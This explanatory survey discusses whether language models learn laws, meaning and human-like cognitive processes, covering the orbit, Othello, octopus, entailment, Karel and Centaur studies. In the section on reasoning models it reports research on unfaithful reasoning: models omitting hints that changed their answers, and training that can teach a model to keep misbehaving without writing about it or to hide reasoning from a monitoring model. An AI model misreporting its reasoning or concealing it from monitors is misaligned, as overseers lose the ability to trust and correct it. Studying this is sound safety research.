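In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts well has found the law behind its data. Their main example comes from astronomy, where Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' paths as ellipses and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. The researchers trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next.

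The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had used something like that law to predict the paths, it should have adapted easily. But the forces it predicted were wrong, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got one that made no physical sense. Different samples of solar systems led to different formulas. The network seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb instead of a single law.

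The same group also examined networks trained on Othello. When these networks had to reconstruct the board, they sometimes got discs wrong but produced a board with the same legal next moves. This qualifies the earlier Othello result. Next-token training encourages a network to keep information that helps it predict the next move, and two positions with the same legal moves are interchangeable for that purpose, even though their legal moves may differ later in the game.

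The orbit experiment shows that a network can make excellent predictions without having found the simple law that generated the data. It doesn't show that networks can't learn physical laws. The transformer saw only lists of positions, and its task didn't require it to calculate a force. It may also have represented something closer to Newton's law that the additional training failed to bring out. A writer's mind is far more complicated than gravity, and nobody has a formula for it to compare with what a network has learned.

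### Klein's argument from format

Klein takes a position between the critics and those who think that models share human capacities, holding that models do represent facts about language and its structure but organise them differently from humans. Klein calls the way information is organised the format of a representation. A list, for example, has a single order, while a tree also records which items form groups and which groups belong to larger ones. Klein argues that human language processing needs a format with more structure than a list, and that transformers can't support one.

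The argument relies on a property that Klein calls substring invariance. Because attention in a text-generating model uses only earlier tokens, adding words to the end of a text doesn't change what the model computes for the words before them. It processes "When lions eat humans" the same way whether the text stops there or continues with "they get a bad". Klein then compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but a reader can't tell which until later in the sentence. By then the model can't change what it computed at "fish". Klein infers that the model can't attach later words to earlier structure, which it would have to do to build a tree.

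Klein offers an explicitly speculative explanation of how a system limited to lists could write so well. It uses automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. In the example of the lamp with 100 switches, an automaton could go through the switches in order and flip its state between "on" and "off" each time it reached a switch that was on and in the secret group. This takes 100 steps. A network can get the same result by a shortcut, adding up those switches all at once and checking whether the total is odd. In 2022 Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed that such shortcuts exist for a great many automata and that transformers are well suited to learning them.

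Klein starts from the proposal that a language model computes shortcuts for some automaton that could have produced its training text. Many different automata can produce the same finite collection of texts, so this one need not resemble the human mind. Klein therefore concludes that models capture the text but not the capacities of the people who wrote it.

The weak step in Klein's argument is from substring invariance to lists. Klein concedes that a model could store a tree if each later position carried information about the whole structure so far, but sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this. The state at "need" could record that "fish" was a verb, since attention at that point can read what the model stored earlier. Similarly, people listening to the sentence can't change how they first heard "fish" and can only revise their present understanding of the sentence. Each position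 also doesn't have to carry much information. The number of open brackets is enough for the bracket grammar, and people rarely nest clauses more than a few levels deep.

Klein also stresses that a transformer's basic operations treat all earlier positions alike, so no pair of words has a privileged connection. This is true of the operations, but their results depend on the words. At the line break in a couplet, one attention head in Gemma-3-27B put about 99 percent of its weight on the word that the next line had to rhyme with. A single link isn't a tree, but a network that can make such links has the parts needed to build one.

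There is also direct evidence of hierarchical structure. GPT-2's success with "The keys to the cabinet" and the behaviour of Ahuja's networks suggest that models learn which words belong together. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments that found grammatical structure in models' internal states and changed the models' behaviour by altering it. Some of these representations are shared across languages. Futrell and Mahowald also warn that a powerful enough probe can find structure that isn't there, and acknowledge that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly or generalise differently from people. The evidence therefore makes it hard to maintain that models have only lists, though it doesn't show that they parse sentences as people do.

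Klein's broader conclusion, that models and people have similar abilities that come from different mechanisms, doesn't depend on that claim. Klein compares them to butterflies and hummingbirds, unrelated animals that both evolved long tongues for drinking nectar. The addition study supports this conclusion for at least one ability. But the feature that turned volume 36 into 1995 worked on the quantities the text was about, so a difference in mechanism doesn't imply that models capture only the corpus.

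## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A network could represent quantities, phrases and board positions and still not understand the words it writes. The universal approximation theorem doesn't settle this question. Its conditions concern properties such as continuity and compactness, and Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that they don't include whether people can make sense of the function. Pierucci and colleagues expect training on human writing to give models many human concepts, but suspect that models also use distinctions for which people have no concept. One of their arguments is that there are more ways to divide an infinite set of internal states into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions have no description. The same is true of the possible temperatures of a cup of tea, and they accept that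 only experiments can show which divisions a trained model uses.

The answer also depends on what "meaning" is, because a learner could grasp some kinds of meaning and not others. In one sense, the meaning of a word is what it refers to, so "rain" means water falling from clouds. In another, it is how the word relates to other expressions. Someone who knows the meaning of "rain" in this sense knows that "it rained all day" implies "it rained in the morning", and that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. In a third sense, meaning is what a speaker intends to convey. A diarist who writes "I took an umbrella because it looked like rain" may intend this as an excuse for having carried one on a dry day.

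### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), gave the best-known argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

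As long as A makes small talk, the octopus may pass for B. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how well it works, the octopus can still write "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and can't help.

The argument behind the story has three premises. A language model's training data consist only of form, the marks on the page. Meaning is a relation between form and the intentions people use it to communicate, which lie outside language. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover that relation. Bender and Koller apply the same reasoning to conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same whoever uses it.

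The first premise is true by definition for a model trained only on text. The second depends partly on how meaning is defined. Bender and Koller accept that a network can learn which words are similar, but they call this a weak reflection of meaning. Under their definition, a system that knew the role of every word but nothing outside language would not know what any word meant.

The third premise is the factual claim, and Bender and Koller support it with two simpler cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and on photographs that are not linked to the text, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and say the unfairness shows what is missing from the training data.

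They also cite studies in which Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio. Since television shows many of the things words refer to, these studies are better evidence that children need interaction than that they need contact with those things. The studies also don't establish what a neural network, which is a very different kind of learner, could learn from trillions of words.

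Bender and Koller predicted that a system that hadn't learned meaning would eventually give answers that revealed this. When they asked GPT-2 how to use sticks against a bear, one of its answers was to strap the sticks to your chest and run. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can explain how to build a catapult. Their training text includes encyclopedias and survival manuals, which gives them an advantage over the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment that had read only two people's messages. But Bender and Koller hold that the amount of text is irrelevant to whether a system learns meaning.

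If a text-only model passes such tests, either it has learned some meaning or the tests don't require it. Bender and Koller considered both possibilities for translation. They wrote that if models trained on separate texts in two languages translated as well as models trained on matching sentences, this would either seem to contradict their conclusion or show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The second response protects their conclusion, but anyone who gives it whenever a model succeeds can no longer cite the octopus's failure as evidence. In the 2026 taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy therefore finds two claims in Bender and Koller's paper. The first is about what models can learn to do, which experiments can test. The second is that models trained only on form are the wrong kind of system to have meaning, whatever they do.

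### Replies to the argument

In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) compares the octopus to an astronomer. Early astronomers saw lights moving across the sky and didn't know what caused the motion. They couldn't interfere with the planets, but they eventually found a good theory by looking for a simple one that fit the observations. The octopus could likewise consider many theories of what the islanders are discussing and choose the simplest one that explains their messages. Without a preference for simplicity, it would have a practically infinite number of theories to choose from.

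The octopus might also share some experiences with the islanders. If certain words appear when the tide is high, the octopus could work out which words concern tides, and then perhaps follow conversations about the moon and gravity. Guerzhoy suggests that mathematical and physical constants such as π could play a similar role even if the octopus felt no tides. Text also contains some of the things it describes. The word "three" often comes before a list of three items, and the word "comma" refers to a character that language models receive all the time.

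These clues don't extend easily to coconuts. The octopus might infer that a coconut is hard and round and grows on a tree, but it would know "hard", "round" and "tree" only through other words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, as Nunes and Antunes (2024) explain in *Machines of Meaning*. The octopus can have a simple theory that relates the words to one another correctly but doesn't determine what they refer to.

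In response, Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from how it relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates their view with "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which people don't learn by perceiving examples. On this view, to tell whether a model has meanings, one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because looking at its architecture, training data or objective isn't enough.

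This account works better for "prime number" than for "rain". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even if meaning is explained through inference, it requires some interaction with the world, because part of knowing the word "cat" is being able to say "this is a cat" when one appears. Patel and Pavlick's experiment with the rotated colour space shows how relations can leave open what words refer to. The relations among the colours fitted both the real names and the rotated ones, and only the examples in the prompt determined which set was in use.

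In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that words must refer to things but deny that each speaker needs contact with those things. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the argument, people can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community in which his name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in much the same way. This kind of reference doesn't require accurate beliefs. Many people know Peano only as the first person to state the axioms of arithmetic that bear his name. Richard Dedekind stated them earlier, but these people are still referring to Peano when they use his name.

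If this is right, a model's "rain" refers to rain even though the model has never experienced it. But belonging to the community may require a certain intention. A person who picks up a name normally intends to use it for whatever others use it for, and it is unclear whether a model has any such intention. Inherited reference also requires little knowledge. Someone who overhears the word "quark" can ask what a quark is, and thereby refer to quarks, while knowing almost nothing about them.

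*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### What a learner can recover from assertions

Programmers often include tests in their code, such as a line asserting that x equals 3. They normally assert things they expect to be true, so these lines contain clues about what the rest of the code means. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a learner could recover from such clues. Its imaginary learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a correct answer. Real text provides less information, because it contains only some of the possible assertions and includes false ones.

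The learner has to give each expression a code. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from two codes whether their expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense.

Merrill and colleagues proved that meaning can be learned from text alone when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in a language of simple sums. The learner gives each expression a numerical code that represents its value. To find the code for "2+6", it goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", so the code is the position of "8" in that order. "5+3" gets the same code. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression it started with.

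Even in this favourable case, the learner can tell from the codes which expressions are equal, but not which numbers they refer to.

The task can become impossible when an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose a program checks whether a number n is less than a secret limit, which may be infinite. The learner can make only a finite number of queries before it chooses its codes. Suppose the limit is infinite and the largest n it queries is 1,000. It would have received the same answers if the limit were 1,001, and would have chosen the same codes. But when n is 1,001, the check gives "True" if the limit is infinite and "False" if it is 1,001, so the codes must be wrong in one of the two cases.

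The proof depends on requiring the learner to be right for every n, however large. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find the limit with about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues compare the secret limit to a cryptographic key, and a person without the key would fail too. They think a similar result probably holds for natural language but don't prove it. People understand one another without being right in every possible context, so the theorem is weak evidence that text can't teach ordinary understanding.

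### Entailment in an ideal model's probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the reverse. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions about speakers, which sentences entail which can be determined from the probabilities of texts.

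The first assumption is that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that a third of speakers believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one and a third believe he has two. The only available sentences are "no cats", "at least one" and "at least two", and everyone writes two sentences. Only someone who believes John has two cats can write "at least two", and each time that person could equally have written "at least one". The text "at least two, at least two" therefore has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, and so does "at least two, at least one". The theorem is that x entails y exactly when p(xy), the probability of writing x and then y, equals p(xx), the probability of writing x twice.

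In the other direction, the probabilities differ. "At least one, at least one" has a probability of 5/12, because people who believe John has one cat always write "at least one." "At least one, at least two" has a probability of only 1/12. A model that had learned the exact probabilities would therefore contain the information that having two cats entails having one, although nobody stated the rule.

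Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random, so the second theorem uses a more realistic kind of speaker, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. These speakers prefer sentences that give the listener more information and cost less effort to say:

p(y | x, beliefs) ∝ exp(α × information − cost)

The information is whatever y adds to x, and α sets how much the speaker values it. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

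p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. If x already entails y, then adding y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. The theorem assumes that listeners absorb everything the first time, so repeating something never helps them.

The result contradicts the claim that form contains no information about meaning, but the meaning recovered is only how sentences relate to each other. If John had coconuts instead of cats in every situation, and speakers kept using the same words, all the probabilities and entailments would stay the same.

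Extracting entailments by counting sentences would also take far too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that it would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but the formula uses the probability of saying y twice. Speakers do this so rarely that a model can get the probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss. The test worked on simulated speakers with seven possible utterances, but the researchers doubted that it would work on the large models of the time.

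Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled. The models' probabilities distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and better models generally did so more accurately. But on the broad collections, sentences that followed logically from the previous one were more likely to come next, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The predicted direction worked better only for some special cases, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

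This is probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In samples of books, news, reviews and other web text, between 2 and 19 sentences in every 1,000 followed logically from the five before them, while ideal Gricean speakers should produce at most a few in 100,000. Some writers were repeating a point for emphasis, like the reviewer who complained of finding a lemon in a beer and added that it was not an orange. Others were summing up or drawing a conclusion. The researchers found that repeating something in case a reader missed it couldn't explain the reversal, but that stating a conclusion after an explanation might. They acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could be responsible.

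The test may also partly detect similarity. A sentence that follows from another usually shares its topic and many of its words, which could make it more likely to come next even in a model that had learned nothing about entailment. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 study by Tom McCoy and colleagues in which an earlier model, BERT, relied on overlapping words to judge entailment and did worse than chance when that cue was misleading. The 2024 experiment shows that the probabilities contain information related to entailment, but it is much weaker evidence that models learned it in the way the theorem describes.

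### A robot on a grid

Programming languages allow a cleaner test because they define exactly what each command does. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which commands steer a robot around a grid with obstacles. Their version had five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick up a marker.

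Researchers trained a transformer on 500,000 random programs. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids the program produced from them, but never a grid partway through a run. After training, they gave the model new pairs of grids, and 92.4 percent of the programs it wrote produced the right results.

The researchers then trained probes to read the model's internal state as it wrote each command and identify the robot's position, its direction, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The most powerful probe averaged about 82 percent accuracy. The probes' accuracy rose during the second half of the model's training, along with the share of correct programs.

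Even if the model's internal states only listed the commands so far, a probe this powerful might learn what each command does and work out the robot's position from the list. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, so that, for example, "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to find the robot's new positions from the model's original internal states. If those states contained only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.

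The new probes were less accurate, with accuracy falling from 82 to 76 percent for the most powerful probe and from 63 to 53 percent for the simplest. The drops were smaller when the researchers only swapped left and right, which mostly produces a mirror image of the robot's path. The internal states therefore contained information about what the commands really do. But the new probes' high scores suggest that a good part of the original accuracy could have come from the probe itself. The researchers also didn't alter the represented position to see whether the model would write a different program, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used the information.

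Jin and Rinard's result bears on a concession by Bender and Koller, who accepted that a learner could get the meaning of code from examples of inputs and outputs, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Jin and Rinard trained their model only to predict the next token, without equipping it in this way. Their experiment doesn't test Bender and Koller's original Java case, in which the training text contains no inputs or outputs.

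The robot example also has an advantage over the umbrella example because the robot's whole world is a grid that can be written as tokens. The training text therefore contained both the commands and the things they act on, whereas text about the weather contains the word "rain" and descriptions of rain, but not rain itself. The experiment is good evidence that next-token training can connect words to things when both are in the data, but weaker evidence about what happens when the data contains only the words.

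### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn only from form. They allow that a model could learn meaning to the extent that its training data reflect what people are trying to communicate. As Guerzhoy notes, this could include models trained on images as well as text, or on code with its expected outputs. Many current chatbots learn from captioned pictures, the results of running programs and people's ratings, so the argument as originally stated doesn't apply to them.

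These additions help with different kinds of meaning. A picture of a wet street with the caption "rain" gives a model evidence about what the word refers to. Running a program shows what the code does, which the Java case left out. A query to a weather service returns an answer that depends on whether it is raining. Ratings contain some information about what a speaker intended, because people tend to prefer replies that do what they asked. The base models in Kwon's experiment could infer some of these intentions without ratings.

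Nunes and Antunes set a higher standard for grounding a symbol. The learner must learn from the situations in which people use the symbol, guided by its own goals, and must have causal connections to the world that don't pass through an outside observer. Their example is Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could perceive a room, plan and act, but whose programmers had worked out by hand how its words corresponded to things. A chatbot trained on captioned photographs learns that correspondence for itself, but other people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. By this standard, both are only partly grounded.

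Huh and colleagues found a partial match between language models and vision models, which suggests that text-only training may still provide much of what a model needs to connect words with pictures. If the match were close enough, a system could line up words and images without any captions. Since the match is fairly loose, some paired examples are probably necessary. But a model that has already learned how "rain" relates to thousands of other words may need far fewer pictures of rain than an untrained one.

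## How models compare with human writers, readers and decision-makers

If a language model has learned the mental process behind human writing, it should work in some respects as people do when they write. Finished texts reveal little about how people write, so psychologists have studied writers at work.

### How people write

In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes of Carnegie Mellon University published the best-known model of the writing process. Its three main parts are planning, translating and reviewing, as Le, Wang and colleagues explain in *ScholaWrite* (2025). Planning includes setting goals, finding ideas and organising them, translating means putting the ideas into words, and reviewing means judging and changing the text.

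In Flower and Hayes's think-aloud protocols, writers said whatever came to mind as they worked, and the researchers compared the recordings with the drafts. The writers planned in the middle of sentences, and rereading a paragraph could give them a new goal for the next one. This is evidence against fixed stages, in which planning would come first and reviewing last. However, people can report only the thoughts they are aware of, and talking may change how they write.

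Software that records keystrokes doesn't interrupt the writer. Studies that use it have generally found that people pause longer before a new sentence than before a new word, presumably because they are deciding what to say. Most such studies cover short tasks, but Le and colleagues recorded ten graduate students in computer science over four months as they wrote five research papers. The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. One of them deleted 11,739 words while adding 17,387. (Text that a writer moves may count as both.)

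Annotators labelled each of the 61,504 recorded actions with one of 15 intentions, such as generating ideas or improving clarity. They classed 57 percent as producing text, about a quarter as revision and about a tenth as planning. The students switched among these often, producing text for about two minutes at a time on average, and 57 percent of working sessions involved at least three intentions. In the last third of a project, the students revised for clarity more than twice as often as in the first third, but they were still planning sections.

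These records give only coarse evidence of the steps people take. Annotators inferred the intentions, and the software did not record anything the students worked out away from the computer. Ten computer scientists writing papers may also work very differently from a novelist or a diarist.

### Writing one token at a time

A model that is sampling text adds each token to the end and cannot delete earlier ones. It uses the same number of computational steps for a comma as for the word that decides an argument. A diarist might first write "I took an umbrella because it was going to rain", find this too definite, and change the ending to "it looked like rain", but the model's training text contains only the final version.

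Models and human writers overlap in how they plan and revise. Some models choose a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it, so a model can plan even though it produces words in order. People often send short messages without revising them. A model can also reread its draft and write a better one, which is easy in programs that let it edit files.

Le and colleagues tested whether models can predict a writer's next intention. Given only the current text, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.41 out of 1. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, scored 0.64 after training on part of the keystroke data. The task is somewhat unfair, because a writer could reasonably do several things next, and the annotators had seen what the writer did. BERT's higher score suggests that GPT-5 had difficulty partly because it had seen few keystroke records.

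In another experiment, the researchers trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the students' edits, then had it revise a text 100 times, choosing an intention each time. It alternated between drafting and revising much as people do and also did some planning, whereas the original Llama mostly kept to one kind of activity. But all three human judges preferred the original's writing for fluency and coherence, and one of the trained model's revisions contained the phrase "teachpreviously trained to a load". The trained model's edits matched its chosen intentions about 16% of the time, compared with 38% for the original. It had learned the order of writers' activities better than how to carry them out, so even training on a record of the writing process can lead to superficial imitation.

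### The process gap

Richardson and colleagues use the term "process gap" for the difference between producing the outputs of thinking and carrying out the thinking. They trace it to the training data, which contains little about abandoned approaches, colleagues' objections or the gradual development of judgment because people rarely record these. They argue that more finished text can't close the gap, just as nobody learns to paint by looking at finished paintings.

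Most published writing shows only the finished text, but there are exceptions. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, programmers store successive versions of their code, and forum threads preserve wrong answers along with the replies that corrected them. A network can also learn things that its training data doesn't show directly. The Othello network saw only lists of moves, but it learned to represent the board because this helped it predict the moves. A network might similarly infer how a writer reached a conclusion if the writer's reasoning affected the wording, but it couldn't recover a false start that left no trace in the finished text.

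People learn to paint by trying, failing and trying again. Next-token training on other people's text doesn't involve this kind of practice, but training by reward involves something like it.

### What reasoning models add

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The models produce their own failed attempts, so this training doesn't require a record of anyone else's. Their written steps often contain false starts and corrections, which affect what they write next.

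This brings the model's process closer to a person's but doesn't make it human, since rewards can also reinforce steps that no person would take. The written steps may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Reasoning models often don't mention what led them to an answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models multiple-choice questions with hints to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly misreported its method when it claimed to have carried the 1, although it gave that explanation after answering, whereas the reasoning models wrote theirs before.

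People also give false accounts of their reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right most often, but none mentioned its position when asked why. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't distinguish a model from a person. But because explanations can be unfaithful, reasoning that looks human isn't good evidence of a human process.

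A better test is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model adding the numbers from 1 to 100 writes "100 × 101 = 10,100", and a researcher changes the result to 10,300 before the model continues. If it answers 5,150, it used the written number. If it still answers 5,050, it either corrected the error or didn't need the step. Researchers have run such tests since 2023. Richardson and colleagues conclude from this and other work that the result depends mainly on how hard the task is and how developers trained the model. On easy tasks the written steps may have no effect, but when a model needs them, it has difficulty hiding what it is doing from a second model that reads its reasoning. Even then, the written steps can leave out some influences on the answer.

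Training can make this evidence less reliable. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it can learn to keep misbehaving without writing about it. Rewarding correct intermediate steps improves those steps, but Richardson and colleagues point out that it gives a model no credit for trying and discarding alternatives, admitting uncertainty or reconsidering the question.

They credit reasoning models with only one of their seven features of intelligent activity, trial and revision, and only on tasks hard enough to need the written steps. Other systems do somewhat better. Programming agents, for example, change their plans when tests fail, but they mostly guess what an unclear request means. Standard debates among similar agents seem to do little to make the agents hold one another accountable, since the average belief stays about the same from one round to the next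 and a majority vote does almost as well as the debate.

Richardson and colleagues apply a demanding standard when they object that a person always sets the system's goal, since a student in an exam doesn't choose the question either. A more important difference is that most released models keep the same parameters from one task to the next. Reading its old notes gives a model more information but doesn't change its parameters, whereas spending a year on a thesis changes how a student writes. Reasoning models do try and revise approaches to hard problems, but most of this evidence doesn't compare their steps with a person's.

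### Centaur and human choices

Choices in psychology experiments are much simpler than writing, and researchers have good models of many of them. In July 2025 Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the language model Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Each transcript explains the task in words and then lists what happened, such as which of two slot machines the participant chose and how many points they won. The researchers computed the training loss only on the tokens for people's choices.

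Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data it hadn't seen. Its average penalty was 0.44, the same as if it had given every choice people made a probability of 0.64. Models that psychologists designed for these tasks averaged 0.56, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments compared.

Centaur also predicted people's choices when the experiments differed from those in its training data. One training task involved spaceships that travel to planets, and Centaur did better than a specialised model when the story was about magic carpets instead. It also did better than a specialised model on a slot-machine task with three machines, when the closest training tasks had two. The training data included no logic questions, but Centaur predicted people's answers to them better than the original Llama did.

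People usually take longer over choices that could easily go either way, and Centaur's probabilities accounted for more of the variation in people's response times than those of Llama or the specialised models. This is some evidence beyond the choices themselves, but Centaur's probabilities only indicate which choices are hard, and Centaur doesn't take longer over them.

### What Centaur relies on

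Several critics argue that Centaur predicts choices without using much of what people base their choices on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had done best. In one condition they removed the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, and in a third they removed everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

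Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, even without the instructions or with the misleading ones. Given only the key presses, it beat them on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

A person's earlier key presses can help a lot in predicting the next one. If someone repeats their previous choice 80 percent of the time, a model that knows only this has an average penalty of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two keys. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns. When they gave Centaur no task, it still outperformed specialised models, but when they removed the earlier choices, it did worse than those models on some tasks. Namazova,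 Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the original comparison also put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit such a model to each participant and then predict that person's later choices, but here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Centaur, however, could pick up those people's habits from the transcript.

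The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur's task was to predict what a participant did, and the transcript showed someone pressing other keys despite the instruction to press J. A human reader or a good predictive model would infer that this person was ignoring the instruction. The condition with only key presses is stronger evidence because it contains no task to understand. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the full transcript than in any of the altered conditions, so it used some of the information those conditions removed.

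*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) points out that the participants in the 160 experiments did 160 different tasks, while Centaur did the same task every time, which was to predict how a story about a participant continues from its beginning. This is Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting a person and being one, and it explains how a model could predict people's choices without choosing as they do.

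Predicting the next choice is also easier than behaving like a participant from beginning to end. Namazova and colleagues used a task with two slot machines, one of which pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. After 50 rounds the two swap. A model that simply expects people to repeat their last choice predicts most rounds correctly, but if it plays the game itself, it tends to stay with the wrong machine after the swap. When Centaur played, feeding its own choices back into the transcript, some runs never switched. The original Llama adapted better, although its predictions were worse. (The standard of comparison here was a simple learning model, not people.)

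The two teams seem to disagree about another task, in which participants choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because what they learn will be useful later. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur won about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't explore more when it had more choices left. Both findings could be true, since Centaur could match people's totals without matching their pattern from round to round. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people.

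Other critics question whether Centaur explains human behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and expects the same method to fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that people did not produce. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. For example, people can hold only a few digits in mind at once, whereas a transformer can refer back to a long list. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises Centaur for having no explicit mechanism for planning ahead in the spaceship task. This last objection is incomplete, because a trained network can contain a mechanism that nobody built into it, and finding out whether Centaur does would require examining its internal workings.

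Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and give an example of how it could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. DeepSeek's R1 produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion only to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule didn't. In those cases people had followed a better expert against the majority, so the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new rule fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and people can understand it. It is still a hypothesis about mental steps, inferred from people's choices, but it is specific enough to test.

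Whalen reported in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that Binz had said Centaur needed outside validation. Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's results while reporting *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but the team did not respond before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks didn't refute the wider project, but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof.

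Centaur is strong evidence that a language model can match people's outputs, at least one choice at a time, but weak evidence that it uses the same steps. In Rmus and colleagues' experiment with thirty cognitive tasks, Centaur behaved more like people than the most capable AI agents did, but measures of how it did the tasks still distinguished it from people. According to Richardson and colleagues, further training on those measures brought a model closer to people on the training tasks but helped little on new ones.

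### Imitating one researcher

Whereas Centaur learned from thousands of people, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn how one particular person thinks. For *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, they collected papers by 217 AI researchers and grouped each person's work by topic. A model read about a researcher's earlier topics and then had to work out how that researcher would approach their latest topic. The change of topic was meant to prevent the model from succeeding by copying the person's usual methods.

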